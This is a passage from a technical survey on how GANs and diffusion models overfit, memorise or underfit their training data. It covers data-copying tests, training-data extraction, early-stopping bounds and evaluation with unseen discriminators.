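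Adding noise lowered the divergence, although it makes the images worse and should have raised it. With ε = 1, noisy copies of 1,000 digits had a much lower divergence than all 60,000 clean training digits. The noisy digits were still recognisable. The network also gave noisy copies of 10,000 digits the same score as noisy copies of 60,000.

The measuring network probably detects copying by memorising repeated images. Thanh-Tung and Tran generated fresh noise throughout its training, so no image appeared twice and the noise scored as varied output.

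Their remedy is to generate a fixed set of images before training the network. When they fixed the set at 60,000 noisy digits, the network could learn the individual images, and the divergence rose with the noise as it should. But a fixed set of 60,000 images from a perfect generator is equivalent to 60,000 fresh real digits, so on average it scores no better than the clean training set. The fixed set must therefore be larger than the training set to show that a generator beats memorisation.

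The noise problem was much smaller for real GANs. Thanh-Tung and Tran trained GANs on subsets of MNIST and scored them both ways. The fixed sets gave slightly higher divergences, which suggests that GAN outputs contain much less noise than the artificial copies.

They also propose measuring the generator's complexity. If a generator has memorised two images, it tends to output one and then jump abruptly to the other as its noise vector moves steadily between the points that produce them. They define complexity as the output's largest rate of change along such a path, averaged over many pairs of noise vectors, and add it to the divergence from the training data. A generator that copies its training data has low divergence but high complexity. The weight between the two terms is arbitrary, and they had not tested how the choice affects results in practice.

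### The data-copying test

Meehan and colleagues' test needs no neural net divergence. It relies on the fact that fresh real images have some typical distance from the training set, and a generator that learned the real distribution should produce images at the same typical distance. The test has five steps:

1. Find the distance from each generated image to its nearest training image, and do the same for each held-out real image. For photographs, measure the distances between features and not pixels.
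2. Compare every generated image with every held-out image. Count the pairs in which the generated image is further from the training set, and call the count U.
3. Convert U to a standard score. With n held-out and m generated images, Z_U = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).
4. Group the training images into clusters, and repeat the comparison separately within each cluster that contains enough images.
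5. Average the cluster scores, weighting each by its share of the held-out images. The result is called C_T.

A perfect generator has an average Z_U of 0. A strongly negative score means copying, and a strongly positive one means that the generated images lie too far from the training data. For example, 100 generated and 100 held-out images form 10,000 pairs. If the generated image is further from the training data in 4,000 of them, Z_U = (4,000 − 5,000)/409, or about −2.4. With 10,000 images of each kind, the same 40 percent gives about −24.5, so scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

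Meehan and colleagues checked the test on kernel density estimators, which they could force to copy by narrowing the Gaussian placed on each training point. On two-dimensional data, FID barely changed as the model went from a good fit to near-exact copying. The test statistic, C_T, was close to 0 at the width with the highest likelihood and fell sharply at smaller widths.

They then applied the test to BigGAN on the ImageNet classes coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. They varied truncation, which limits how extreme the noise values may be and so makes images more typical and less varied. The test statistic C_T stayed well below zero until they had almost removed the limit, which suggests that BigGAN's images lie too close to its training set.

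This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each class had only 50 held-out images, enough for three clusters. Two of the clusters shown as examples of copying scored −1.46 and −1.00, and a perfect generator would score at least that low about 7 and 16 percent of the time, respectively. Typical images also tend to lie where training images are dense, so they are close to a training image even if the generator has copied nothing. Clustering reduces this effect but does not remove it within a cluster.

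Copies and bad images can also cancel out. Suppose half of the generated images in a cluster are exact copies and the other half are further from the training set than any held-out image. The generated image is then further away than the held-out image in half of the pairs, so Z_U is 0. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) shows this happening on artificial data that mix copies with distant points. When the share of copies was small, the test missed them even in the most suspicious cluster, whereas a new method that examines each training point separately detected copying in every case.

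Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, found that BigGAN's CIFAR-10 images lie closer to the training set than real images from CIFAR-10.1, a separate test collection, do. Any mismatch between the two collections could account for part of this difference. To reduce copying, they discarded generated images that were too close to a training image before updating the generator. This reduced copying by the C_T measure, in many cases without harming image quality, but roughly doubled the training time. Augmenting the discriminator's inputs did not reduce copying, so a method that helps an overfitted discriminator may not stop the generator from producing images close to the training set.

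### Searching the generator for training images

Comparing generated images with their nearest training images can miss copies, because flipping a face is enough to change its nearest neighbour in pixel distance. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) instead start from a real photograph and adjust the noise vector until the generator's output is as close to it as possible. A generator that has memorised its training set should reproduce training photographs more accurately than held-out ones.

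Their gap measure is the median error on held-out photographs minus the median error on training photographs, divided by the held-out median. They also compare the two full distributions of errors with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and report overfitting when the p-value is below 1 percent. The table shows results for celebrity faces.

| Generator | Training images | Gap in median error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
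| DCGAN | 26,000 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| Residual network with gradient penalty | 26,000 | 0.7% | 0.46 |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 17.5% | 2 × 10^(−18) |
| GLO | 26,000 | 3.7% | 0.21 |
| Autoencoder with a GAN loss | 8,192 | 16.1% | 3 × 10^(−27) |
| Autoencoder with a GAN loss | 26,000 | 1.9% | 0.13 |

GLO has no discriminator and learns to reproduce each training image from a fixed noise vector, which makes memorisation likely. With 128 training images, its gap was 97 percent. Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is undetectable in pure GANs but detectable in GLO and in hybrids that combine a GAN loss with a reconstruction loss.

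The comparison does not show that GANs resist memorisation better than GLO or the hybrid. Attempts to train good GANs on small datasets failed, so the study tested them only on 26,000 faces or more. At 26,000 faces, none of the methods tested, including GLO and the hybrid, showed detectable memorisation.

The search can also fail. For one GAN, it found a plausible match for only 68 percent of training photographs, though ten restarts raised this to 98 percent. For some GANs trained on bedrooms, it could not recover even the GANs' own outputs, so Webster and colleagues left those models out. They also note that a GAN trained on pictures of towers produced a recognisable Eiffel Tower, so a generator's output can reveal what was in its training set without copying any one photograph.

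### How dataset size affects copying

To find out how GANs behave on small datasets, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, used standard procedures to train BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on subsets of face, flower and bedroom datasets, ranging from 200 to 30,000 images. They generated 1,024 images from each trained model and counted those whose pixel distance from the nearest training image was below a threshold chosen to match what people perceive as a copy.

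Both GANs produced almost exact copies when the training set was small, and the share of copies fell as the set grew. Feng and colleagues describe the fall as exponential in both the size and the complexity of the dataset, where complexity is an estimate of how many dimensions the images vary in. But their formula is exponential only in complexity, which grows with the logarithm of size, so it is a power law in size. Halving the share of copies therefore requires multiplying the number of images by a fixed factor, and copying falls more slowly than it would if it were exponential in size.

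They also propose predicting the share of copies from a single small subset. The median error was about 4.6 percentage points when they predicted the share of copies from dataset size, and about 1,600 images when they predicted the dataset size required for a desired share of copies. For BigGAN on bedrooms, the error in dataset size was 14.8 million images.

People rated the images on a five-point scale. In three of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, quality was high for tiny training sets, fell for intermediate ones and rose again for large ones. Good images can therefore come from copying the training images or from learning their distribution, and a generator trained on an intermediate-sized set does neither well. The other three combinations showed only part of this pattern.

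A small dataset does not always lead to copying. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) reports an experiment in which three generators and three discriminators were trained together on a mixture of three Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions. Smaller training sets gave worse results, as expected, but the generated samples were also further from the training set. A generator with too little data may therefore underfit even that data. This may happen because an overfitted discriminator can give the generator gradients that lead neither to the real distribution nor to the training data.

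### Copies among a million samples

A generator can copy training images too rarely for a test based on averages to detect. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated about a million images from each of seven published models trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of the 50,000 training images had near-copies among them.

| Model | Type | Training images extracted | FID |
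|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

All five GANs copied some training images. The GAN with the best FID reproduced 150, or 0.3 percent of its training set, and the diffusion model with the same FID reproduced about twice as many. Nasr and colleagues conclude that better models memorise more, but the trend is weak among the GANs, since DiffBigGAN had the second-best FID and the second-fewest copies. The counts cover distinct training images, so they do not measure what share of a model's output is copied.

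These results are compatible with Webster and colleagues' failure to detect overfitting. If a generator reproduces 0.3 percent of its training images exactly and the rest only as accurately as held-out images, the median error hardly changes. The cumulative error distributions for training and held-out images differ by at most about 0.003, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 1 percent level would need roughly 590,000 images from each set to detect that difference.

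GANs and diffusion models also tended to memorise the same images. A StyleGAN that Nasr and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-10 memorised 361 images, their diffusion model memorised 1,280, and 244 images were in both groups. If the models had memorised images at random, the overlap would be about 10. Some images are evidently easier to memorise for both types of model, though it is not clear why.

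They also tried to guess whether a given image was in the training set, an attack called membership inference. When the attack wrongly flagged one in a thousand images outside the training set, it identified 50 percent of a diffusion model's training images and fewer than 30 percent of a GAN's. For GANs, the attack used the discriminator's loss, so it measures what the discriminator has memorised. A developer who releases only the generator does not expose that information directly.

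### Overfitting without copies

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) distinguishes closeness to the training data from copying. It reports exact statistical tests for memorisation, applied with the same code to diffusion models, VAEs and GANs trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. The GAN generators had 1.2 million parameters.

One GAN was trained on only 50 images, and 83.6 percent of its samples were nearer to a training image than to a held-out one. With equal numbers of training and held-out images, a generator that had learned nothing specific to its training set would score about 50 percent. The difference was significant (p = 0.011), but a test for very close matches only was not (p = 0.56). No sample was closer to a training image than a quarter of the typical spacing between training images. *The Null Is the Hard Part* calls this pattern "overfitting without reproduction", and it appeared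 in every GAN and VAE in the comparison for which a test detected overfitting.

This conflicts with Feng and colleagues' finding that BigGAN and StyleGAN2 reproduce small training sets almost exactly. Those networks are far larger, and Feng and colleagues used a different threshold for counting copies, so either difference could explain the disagreement. Varying the generator's size on the same 50 images, with the same threshold, would show which one matters.

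The 2026 paper also offers a reason why GANs copy less than diffusion models. The exact optimum of a diffusion model's training objective on a finite dataset is the training set, blurred by noise. An adversarial objective requires only that the generated distribution match the data, and the paper argues that nothing in it requires exact pixels, even under complete mode collapse. This argument holds for the limited discriminators that developers use. With an unrestricted discriminator, a generator reaches distance 0 from the training data only by reproducing it exactly. The protection therefore comes from the discriminator's limits and the way training searches for a generator, and a stronger discriminator could weaken it.

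## Underfitting in the generator and its change into overfitting during training

An underfitted generator's samples are still far from its training data, so the sample distance d(P̂_r, P̂_g) is high. Adlam and colleagues define overfitting for both networks but do not separately define underfitting in the generator, so this definition follows the usual meaning for a classifier.

A generator's distance from the training set is high only relative to a baseline, because a finite training set differs even from fresh real data. A sensible baseline is the distance between the training set and a fresh batch of real samples. In the million-point example with every 0/1 function allowed, this baseline is 0.999. A perfect generator is also at distance 0.999 from the 1,000 training points, so it does not underfit. A generator of static is at distance 1, only 0.001 above the baseline. Underfitting is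 easier to see with a smaller discriminator class. If F contains only the function that equals 1 on the million real points and 0 elsewhere, the baseline is 0 and the static generator's distance is 1.

### Approximation error and optimisation error

With unlimited noise, the generator's distance from the training data splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

d(P̂_r, P_g) = inf over P in G of d(P̂_r, P) + [d(P̂_r, P_g) − inf over P in G of d(P̂_r, P)]

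One part of the generator's error is the approximation error, which is large when no distribution in G, the set that the architecture can produce, comes close to the training data. The other is the optimisation error, which is large when G contains a close distribution but training does not find it.

A large enough generator has no approximation error on the training sample. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* quotes a lemma for ReLU generators whose width is at least 7d + 1 and whose size grows with the number of images. These generators can come arbitrarily close to the training set in Wasserstein distance, even if the noise is a single random number. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the required width is 21,505. A generator class that can fit any training set this closely can also memorise it.

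Filippone and Linhard (2026), in *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity*, studied much smaller generators. They trained GANs with a maximum mean discrepancy loss on 2,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. They used noise of 1, 2 or 10 dimensions and generators with zero, one or two hidden layers of 64 units, and ran each combination five times. Every network still had a high loss at the end of training with one-dimensional noise, but reached a low loss with ten-dimensional noise.

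For the network without hidden layers, the cause of underfitting is certainly approximation error. This network multiplies one random number by a fixed vector, so all its outputs lie on a straight line. Points from the Gaussian lie on average 0.80 from even the best-placed line, so no choice of weights brings the Wasserstein distance below 0.80.

The networks with hidden layers are a less clear case. If their units are ReLUs, one hidden layer of 64 units turns the line into a curve with up to 64 bends. This curve could zigzag across the cloud and come much closer to it, so the high loss may be partly optimisation error. Starting training from a zigzag curve would help settle this.

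Whether a generator underfits also depends on the distance used to measure its error. A network fed one-dimensional noise generates points on a curve, which has no area, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence from a two-dimensional Gaussian is always log 2, the maximum. Under the Wasserstein distance, a large enough network can make the approximation error arbitrarily small.

### Modes that the generator drops

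A mode is a cluster of similar data, such as all the church photographs with people in them. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes mode dropping as a model giving too little probability to some modes of the data. The missing images are in the training set, so the generator's distance from that set stays high. Mode dropping is therefore a form of underfitting, even if every picture the generator produces looks excellent.

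Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for objects missing from generated scenes. They ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes, on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, and compared the area that each class covered. Their Fréchet segmentation distance applies the FID formula to these areas.

| Images compared with real bedrooms | Fréchet segmentation distance |
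|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

Even StyleGAN is at about four times the baseline in the last row. The Wasserstein GAN drew too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those right but drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on churches underrepresented people, cars and fences.

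A small area could also mean that the generator draws people so badly that the segmentation network fails to recognise them. To check, Bau and colleagues tried to rebuild real photographs with the generator. Searching for the right noise vector through all 15 layers failed, so they searched for activations in the middle of the network from which the later layers could reproduce the photograph. The later layers can produce any image the whole generator can, so anything they cannot draw, the generator cannot draw either. The method rebuilt the generator's own images almost perfectly, but when it rebuilt real photographs, it left out large human figures instead of distorting them.

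This is good evidence that the trained weights cannot draw these figures, but other weights in the same architecture might, so the experiment does not separate approximation error from optimisation error. Bau and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they point out that rarity does not explain it, since the church generator drew too few people even though people are more common in the training images than some other classes, such as fountains.

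*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* gives two common explanations for why generators miss parts of the data. One is the discriminator's limited capacity. The other is that GAN training may resemble minimising the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P_g‖P_r), which penalises implausible images heavily and missing images lightly. If the data are half cats and half dogs and the generator produces only cats, the reverse divergence is log 2, or 0.69, while KL(P_r‖P_g) is infinite.

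In *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) tested a third explanation, randomness in training. They used 12,800 images from each of three datasets and gave the generator 12,800 fixed noise vectors instead of an unlimited supply. They varied the batch size, since larger batches make the gradients less random. In another run, they added fresh random noise to the fixed vectors at every step. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results as average pixel differences on a scale from 0 to 255.

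| Batch size | Noise vectors | From a generated image to the nearest training image | From a training image to the nearest generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | Fixed | 4.90 | 4.88 |
| 800 | Fixed | 8.04 | 8.43 |
| 200 | Fixed | 24.47 | 24.71 |
| 50 | Fixed | 28.31 | 29.49 |
| 3,200 | Fixed plus fresh noise | 34.39 | 32.16 |

A high number in the last column means the generator misses training images. With the largest batches, it reproduced almost all of them, and its copies were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. The first four rows use the same architecture, loss and type of noise vectors. The network can therefore fit these images, and the much larger distances at batch sizes of 200 and 50 are mostly optimisation error. The loss function alone does not force the generator to drop modes.

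The conclusion is weaker for ordinary GANs. Yazici and colleagues trained the generator only to match 12,800 noise vectors with 12,800 images, whereas an ordinary generator receives new noise at every step and has to turn all of it into plausible images. The last row, where the task is closer to the ordinary one, has the worst scores. Part of the increase in scores could be approximation error.

As the randomness increased, the generator dropped more modes but copied fewer images, which Yazici and colleagues describe as a trade-off between generalisation and mode dropping.

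### Why a low loss does not rule out underfitting

Yazici and colleagues compared the images directly, which gives stronger evidence than the generator's loss because the loss reflects only what one discriminator can detect. Adlam and colleagues, for example, trained generators to zero loss against narrow discriminators, but a second discriminator could still tell the generated images from real ones.

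An inequality from Huang and colleagues shows where the hidden error goes. Let H be the class of functions used to judge the finished generator, for example all 1-Lipschitz functions, and let F be the class of discriminators used in training. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) includes the optimisation error ε, and with unlimited noise the bound is

d_H(P_r, P_g) ≤ 2A + inf over P in G of d_F(P̂_r, P) + ε + S.

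A is the largest distance from a function in H to its closest function in F. S is the sampling error, the smaller of d_F(P_r, P̂_r) and d_H(P_r, P̂_r). The training loss can reveal only the second and third terms.

In the earlier example with the data at −1 and +1, the generator at 0 and straight-line discriminators, d_F is 0 although the Wasserstein distance is 1. The approximation and optimisation errors under d_F are therefore both 0. Between −1 and +1, the function |x| differs by up to ½ from its best-fitting line, and no 1-Lipschitz function has a larger maximum difference. A is therefore ½, and 2A equals the whole error of 1. The corollary of Arora and colleagues on samples that fool a small discriminator shows that larger networks can also fail to detect a lack of variety in the generator's output.

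### One model from underfitting to overfitting

Yang and E bound the error of their simplified GAN at every moment of training. This GAN has a freely adjustable density on the unit cube instead of a generator. No architecture limits the density, so it has no approximation error.

Yang and E's discriminator is a kernel function, built as an average of many ReLU units with fixed random parameters. Training changes only the weight of each unit, and a penalty equal to the average squared weight keeps the weights small. Each unit's best weight is half the difference between its average output on real data and its average output on generated data. With these weights, the loss is, up to a constant, the squared maximum mean discrepancy. Yang and E assume that the discriminator learns much faster than the generated density and therefore always has the best weights. The density then rises wherever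 the discriminator's score is positive and falls wherever it is negative.

Their Theorem 2 bounds the distance between the real distribution P_r and the distribution P_t that the model has learned from m samples by time t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

W_2(P_r, P_t) ≤ √d · B/√t + √d · C·t/√m, with C = 4√(2 ln 2d) + √(2 ln(2/δ)).

B measures how far the starting density is from the real one, in the kernel's norm. W_2, the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances, never exceeds √d, the length of the cube's diagonal.

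The first term, the training error, describes underfitting. It is the distance that would remain if the model trained on the true distribution for time t. The difference between the current density and the target splits into independent patterns, each of which decays as e^(−λt) with its own rate λ. Each pattern has weight λe^(−2λt) in the squared error, which is at most 1/(2et) for any λ. The squared error therefore falls at least as fast as 1/t, and the error at least as fast as 1/√t.

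The second term, the generalisation gap, starts at 0 and grows in proportion to time. For d = 3,072 and 95 percent confidence, C is 19.4. The table gives both terms as fractions of √d, for B = 1 and a million samples.

| Time t | Training-error term | Gap term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.019 | 1.019 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.058 | 0.636 |
| 8.7 | 0.339 | 0.169 | 0.508 |
| 30 | 0.183 | 0.583 | 0.765 |
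| 60 | 0.129 | 1.165 | 1.294 |

At first almost all of the bound is training error, and more training helps. By t = 30 most of it is the gap, and more training makes the bound worse. The best stopping time T is where the slope of the bound is zero:

−B/(2T^(3/2)) + C/√m = 0, so T = (B/(2C))^(2/3) · m^(1/3).

At that time, the gap term is exactly half the training-error term, and the bound is

W_2(P_r, P_T) ≤ 1.89 · √d · B^(2/3) · C^(1/3) · m^(−1/6).

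Raising m from 10,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the best training time by 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, and divides the bound by 100^(1/6), or about 2.15. Halving the bound takes 64 times the data, compared with 256 times for the m^(−1/8) bound that Yang and E prove without the penalty on the weights. They suggest that penalizing a discriminator's parameters may work better than penalizing its scores.

The rate is much better than the m^(−1/d) of the Wasserstein distance between a distribution and its sample, but the bound is still weak. The best bound in this example is 1.09 at 10,000 samples, which is vacuous, and 0.508 at a million. If the real data are spread evenly over the cube, a copy of the training set has an error of about 0.39 on the same scale, so the theorem does not prove at this sample size that stopping early beats copying. With B = 1, proving this takes about five million samples.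 The true error may be far below the bound.

### Where Rademacher complexity enters

Yang and E derive the gap term by comparing two runs from the same starting density, one trained on the sample and the other on the true distribution. The runs drift apart only because the discriminator's units have slightly different averages on the sample and on the true distribution. They therefore drift apart no faster than the largest such difference for any single unit, which is the uniform gap U_r for a class of single ReLU units.

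The same argument as before bounds U_r by twice the Rademacher complexity plus a confidence term. In these units, the absolute values of the parameters add up to at most 1, and the complexity is at most 2√(2 ln 2d)/√m. Doubling this bound gives the first part of C/√m. After time t, the runs are at most tC/√m apart, and the factor √d converts this difference between densities into a Wasserstein distance. C depends on the dimension d only through a logarithm, so the exponent of m does not get worse as d grows.

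Low complexity delays memorisation but does not prevent it. Proposition 4 of Yang and E states that the model trained on the sample eventually converges to the training set. The kernel distance is zero only when two distributions are equal, and each component of the difference between the model and the training set decays at a positive rate, so the optimisation error vanishes over time. Since the approximation error is zero from the start, the model ends up copying the training set exactly.

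A small discriminator can hardly tell a distribution from a sample of it. Arora and colleagues had treated this as a weakness, but Yang and E argue that it is "in fact an advantage". Such a discriminator gives nearly the same training signal for P_r and P̂_r, so the model moves towards the real distribution for a long time before it turns towards the sample. A discriminator that computes the full Wasserstein distance would detect the difference immediately. Yang and E expect a model trained on the squared W_2 distance to move straight towards the training set, with an error on the order of m^(−1/d) along the whole path.

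Both interpretations follow from the same inequality, and which one matters depends on where the generator starts. A generator that starts far from the data benefits because the weak discriminator first leads it close to the real distribution. A generator that already outputs only a fixed set of training images gets almost no signal to add variety.

### What the simplification leaves out

The free density cannot get stuck as a real generator can. If it contains only cats, the discriminator gives dogs a positive score, and the density at dog pictures rises directly. A generator has to move its outputs gradually from cats to dogs, through intermediate images that the discriminator may score badly. The theorem therefore does not account for dropped modes, and in its setting the optimisation error always falls.

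Yang and E argue informally that the gap should also grow like t/√m for a GAN with a generator, because the training signal from the sample still differs from the true one by only about 1/√m. They have not proved this because the loss is not convex in the generator's weights, so small differences between two runs can grow.

The discriminator is also simplified. Its units are fixed, whereas a real network learns its features. The theorem also assumes infinitely many units, and using N units instead adds a term of order √(t/N) to the bound. Keeping this term as small as the others at the best stopping time takes about m^(2/3) units, or 10,000 for a million samples, ignoring constants.

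The theorem also requires the real data to have a density for which B is finite. If some densities of norm R approximate the real one with an error of order 1/R, the rate drops to m^(−1/10). If photographs lie on a lower-dimensional surface in pixel space, they have no density, and the theorem does not apply.

### Early stopping in real GANs

In the StyleGAN2 runs of Karras and colleagues in 2020, FID fell and then rose, and it rose earlier with fewer training images, which resembles the theory. In the simplified model, however, the generator ends up copying the training set. The images generated in the StyleGAN2 runs got worse instead, so by the definitions used here, the discriminator overfitted and left the generator underfitted. Feng and colleagues found that other GANs did copy very small training sets, so both outcomes occur.

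BigGAN's collapse is also much more abrupt than the slow deterioration in the theory. Brock and colleagues show a typical unmodified model collapsing after 200,000 steps, and another collapsing after 125,000 when they held the generator's largest singular values close to 1. Stopping early protected these models from collapse, which is a different problem from memorisation.

The error curve of a real GAN is also not smooth. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) reports that the FID of a DCGAN trained on celebrity faces varied by up to 15 points from one epoch to the next. The FID of a DCGAN trained on handwritten digits jumped to 25 at epoch 300 and recovered by epoch 325. Each score was computed from only 5,000 generated images. A developer who stops training at the first rise in FID may stop far too soon.

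Developers therefore often train for a fixed time and keep the best saved model. *Deciding When to Switch* (2026) computes FID on 50,000 generated images every 5,000 generator updates and reports the lowest value of each run, leaving the CIFAR-10 test images out of the FID reference. Keeping the best model protects against collapse and random drops in quality in the last steps, but not against copying training images, which improves FID.

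Diffusion models match the theory more closely. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found separate phases in several large image and text models, with generalisation improving gradually before memorisation began. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), two groups showed in 2025 that the step at which memorisation begins grows in proportion to dataset size. The gap term in Yang and E's bound reaches a given size earlier, at a time proportional to √m, but it is an upper bound, so it gives only the earliest time at which the gap could be that large.

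Even in diffusion models, when to stop training depends on the measure used. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked a model with about 1.8 million parameters trained on 2,048 images. Its test loss reached a minimum and then rose, while its FID kept improving until the end of training. Developers can at least stop training a diffusion model when its test loss is lowest, but GANs have no equally simple test loss.

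## Testing the definitions with discriminators the generator never saw

A GAN's own loss is a poor test loss because the generator was trained against the discriminator that computes it. A discriminator that was not used to train the generator gives a more independent measurement. In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained such a discriminator to separate validation images from generated ones. Adlam and colleagues (2019) used two kinds of unseen discriminator to look for overfitting in both the generator and the discriminator, and for underfitting in the discriminator.

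### Three discriminators for one generator

The original discriminator trains the generator in the usual way. The auxiliary discriminator trains alongside it on the same data and with the same loss, but starts from different random weights and passes no gradients to the generator. The independent discriminator is trained after the GAN has finished training, and learns to separate real images from an equal number of images made by the finished generator.

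Adlam and colleagues split each set of training images in half and trained the GAN on one half. They then trained one independent discriminator on that half and another on the half the GAN had never used. The table lists the comparisons, with invented example scores.

| Comparison | Failure it should reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original discriminator: training images against test images | Overfitting in the discriminator | 0.3 against 0.0 |
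| Original discriminator against auxiliary discriminator | Underfitting in the discriminator | 0.3 against 0.9 |
| Independent discriminators: unseen half against the generator's half | Overfitting in the generator | 1.0 against 1.0 |

The test for underfitting uses the fact that no 1-Lipschitz discriminator has a true score above the Wasserstein distance W. If an auxiliary discriminator has a true score of 0.9, then W is at least 0.9, and an original discriminator with a true score of 0.3 is at least 0.6 below W.

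The test for generator overfitting relies on the halves being the same size, because the upward bias from a finite sample is then about the same for each score if the generator is equally far from both halves, and it cancels in the difference.

### The 2019 experiment

Each half contained 25,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 32 by 32 pixels, and 45,000 for CelebA, at 64 by 64. Another 10,000 test images were used to check the discriminators. The GANs were convolutional, with spectral normalisation in the discriminator, and trained for 500,000 steps with one update of each network per step. The generator's architecture never changed. The original discriminator had between 8 and 256 channels, while the other discriminators had either the same width or a fixed 64 channels. The independent discriminators trained for 100,000 steps.

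As the original discriminator got wider, the auxiliary and independent scores generally fell, meaning the generated images got closer to the real ones. The samples also looked better. On CIFAR-10, the independent score followed FID fairly well.

The original discriminator's score did not indicate quality. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its score on test images fluctuated around zero at every width, as a random network's would. The auxiliary discriminator scored well above the original, with only a small gap between its scores on training and test images.

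Adlam and colleagues found no overfitting in the generators, either with the independent discriminators or with FID. In one result that did suggest overfitting, independent discriminators with 8 channels gave a higher score on the unseen half of CIFAR-10 than on the generator's half, but the difference disappeared with 64 channels.

The paper contradicts itself on how the original discriminator's training score changes with width. According to the main text, the score falls consistently as channels are added. According to a figure caption, the auxiliary score falls and the original's training score rises. The rise is almost certainly correct. The caption also describes the gap between training and test scores as growing with width, and because the test score is near zero, the training score must grow too. Adlam and colleagues also write that generators trained against narrow discriminators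 brought the original loss to zero, which leaves little room for a further fall. The main text may be describing the loss, whose sign is reversed in the plots.

The same slip may affect their account of CelebA, where they report that the original's test score "decreased" with width. The gap stayed roughly constant there, so the training and test scores rose or fell together.

### Underfitting, or a generator adapted to one opponent?

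Adlam and colleagues interpreted the original discriminator's shortfall as underfitting. Because the auxiliary discriminator had the same architecture, they concluded that the cause must be an interaction between capacity and optimisation. But the two discriminators also had the same data and loss. Apart from their random starting weights, the only difference is that the generator responded only to the original one.

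Suppose generated images differ from real ones in ten ways, and a narrow discriminator can track only one of them at a time. When the original discriminator tracks brightness, the generator soon corrects it and the discriminator's score drops to zero. The original then moves on to contrast, the generator corrects that, and the brightness drifts off again. The auxiliary discriminator tracks sharpness, which the generator isn't being trained to correct, so its score stays high. A discriminator wide enough to track all ten flaws would make the generator correct them together, and the auxiliary score would fall. This fits the finding that the difference between the two discriminators' scores shrank as width increased.

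Later experiments support the idea that small networks differ in which flaws they detect. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, trained StyleGAN2 on faces and then trained classifiers to recognise its images. They next trained new generators to fool one of these classifiers as well as their own discriminator. When that classifier was a ResNet-50, with 23.5 million parameters, other ResNet-50 classifiers recognised only 5 percent of the new images. When it was a MobileNetV2, with 2.3 million parameters, other MobileNetV2 classifiers still recognised 41 percent on average. Generators had to fool several of the small classifiers before they could reliably fool unseen ones. The two networks also differ in design, so capacity may not be the whole explanation.

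The duality gap, a quantity from game theory, separates the two ways in which a GAN can be out of balance. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed it as a substitute for a test loss. With V(D, G) as the GAN objective, it is

max over D′ of V(D′, G) − min over G′ of V(D, G′).

Adding and subtracting V(D, G) splits this into what the discriminator could gain with the generator fixed and what the generator could gain with the discriminator fixed. The difference between the auxiliary and original scores roughly estimates the discriminator's possible gain.

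Both gains can be large in GANs that produce good images. Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (*Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, 2019) trained a GAN on handwritten digits until the images were good, then froze the generator and kept training the discriminator. The discriminator's loss, which had been stable while both networks trained, fell rapidly to near zero. Farnia and Ozdaglar (*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, 2020) instead froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, using three kinds of GAN on two datasets. In all six cases, the generator's loss dropped quickly over the next 10,000 steps and the images became much worse.

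Schäfer and colleagues argue that GANs work because simultaneous training keeps the discriminator from becoming fully trained. They say a fully trained discriminator can separate almost any generated images from real ones and gives poor gradients. This may also explain how a generator can learn from a discriminator that scores zero on unseen images, a puzzle that Adlam and colleagues raise. If the generator corrects each flaw soon after the discriminator finds it, the score returns to zero because the flaw is gone.

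A generator that adapts to one discriminator can still spoil long training runs, as *ROAD* found in one-step text-to-image generation. Its discriminator takes features from a frozen image network through a random mixing of channels. When this mixing was drawn once and kept fixed, as in earlier systems, FID improved quickly, then oscillated and got worse. The gap between average real and generated scores was about 5 with the training mixing and about 0 with a new one. That result alone is weak evidence, because the discriminator's trained layers had only received inputs from the old mixing. In a better test, new linear classifiers were fitted to the mixed features. Generated images were harder for them to recognise through the training mixing than through a new one, so the generator had mainly corrected the flaws visible through the mixing it trained with. Standard augmentation did not materially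 help, but redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the late decline.

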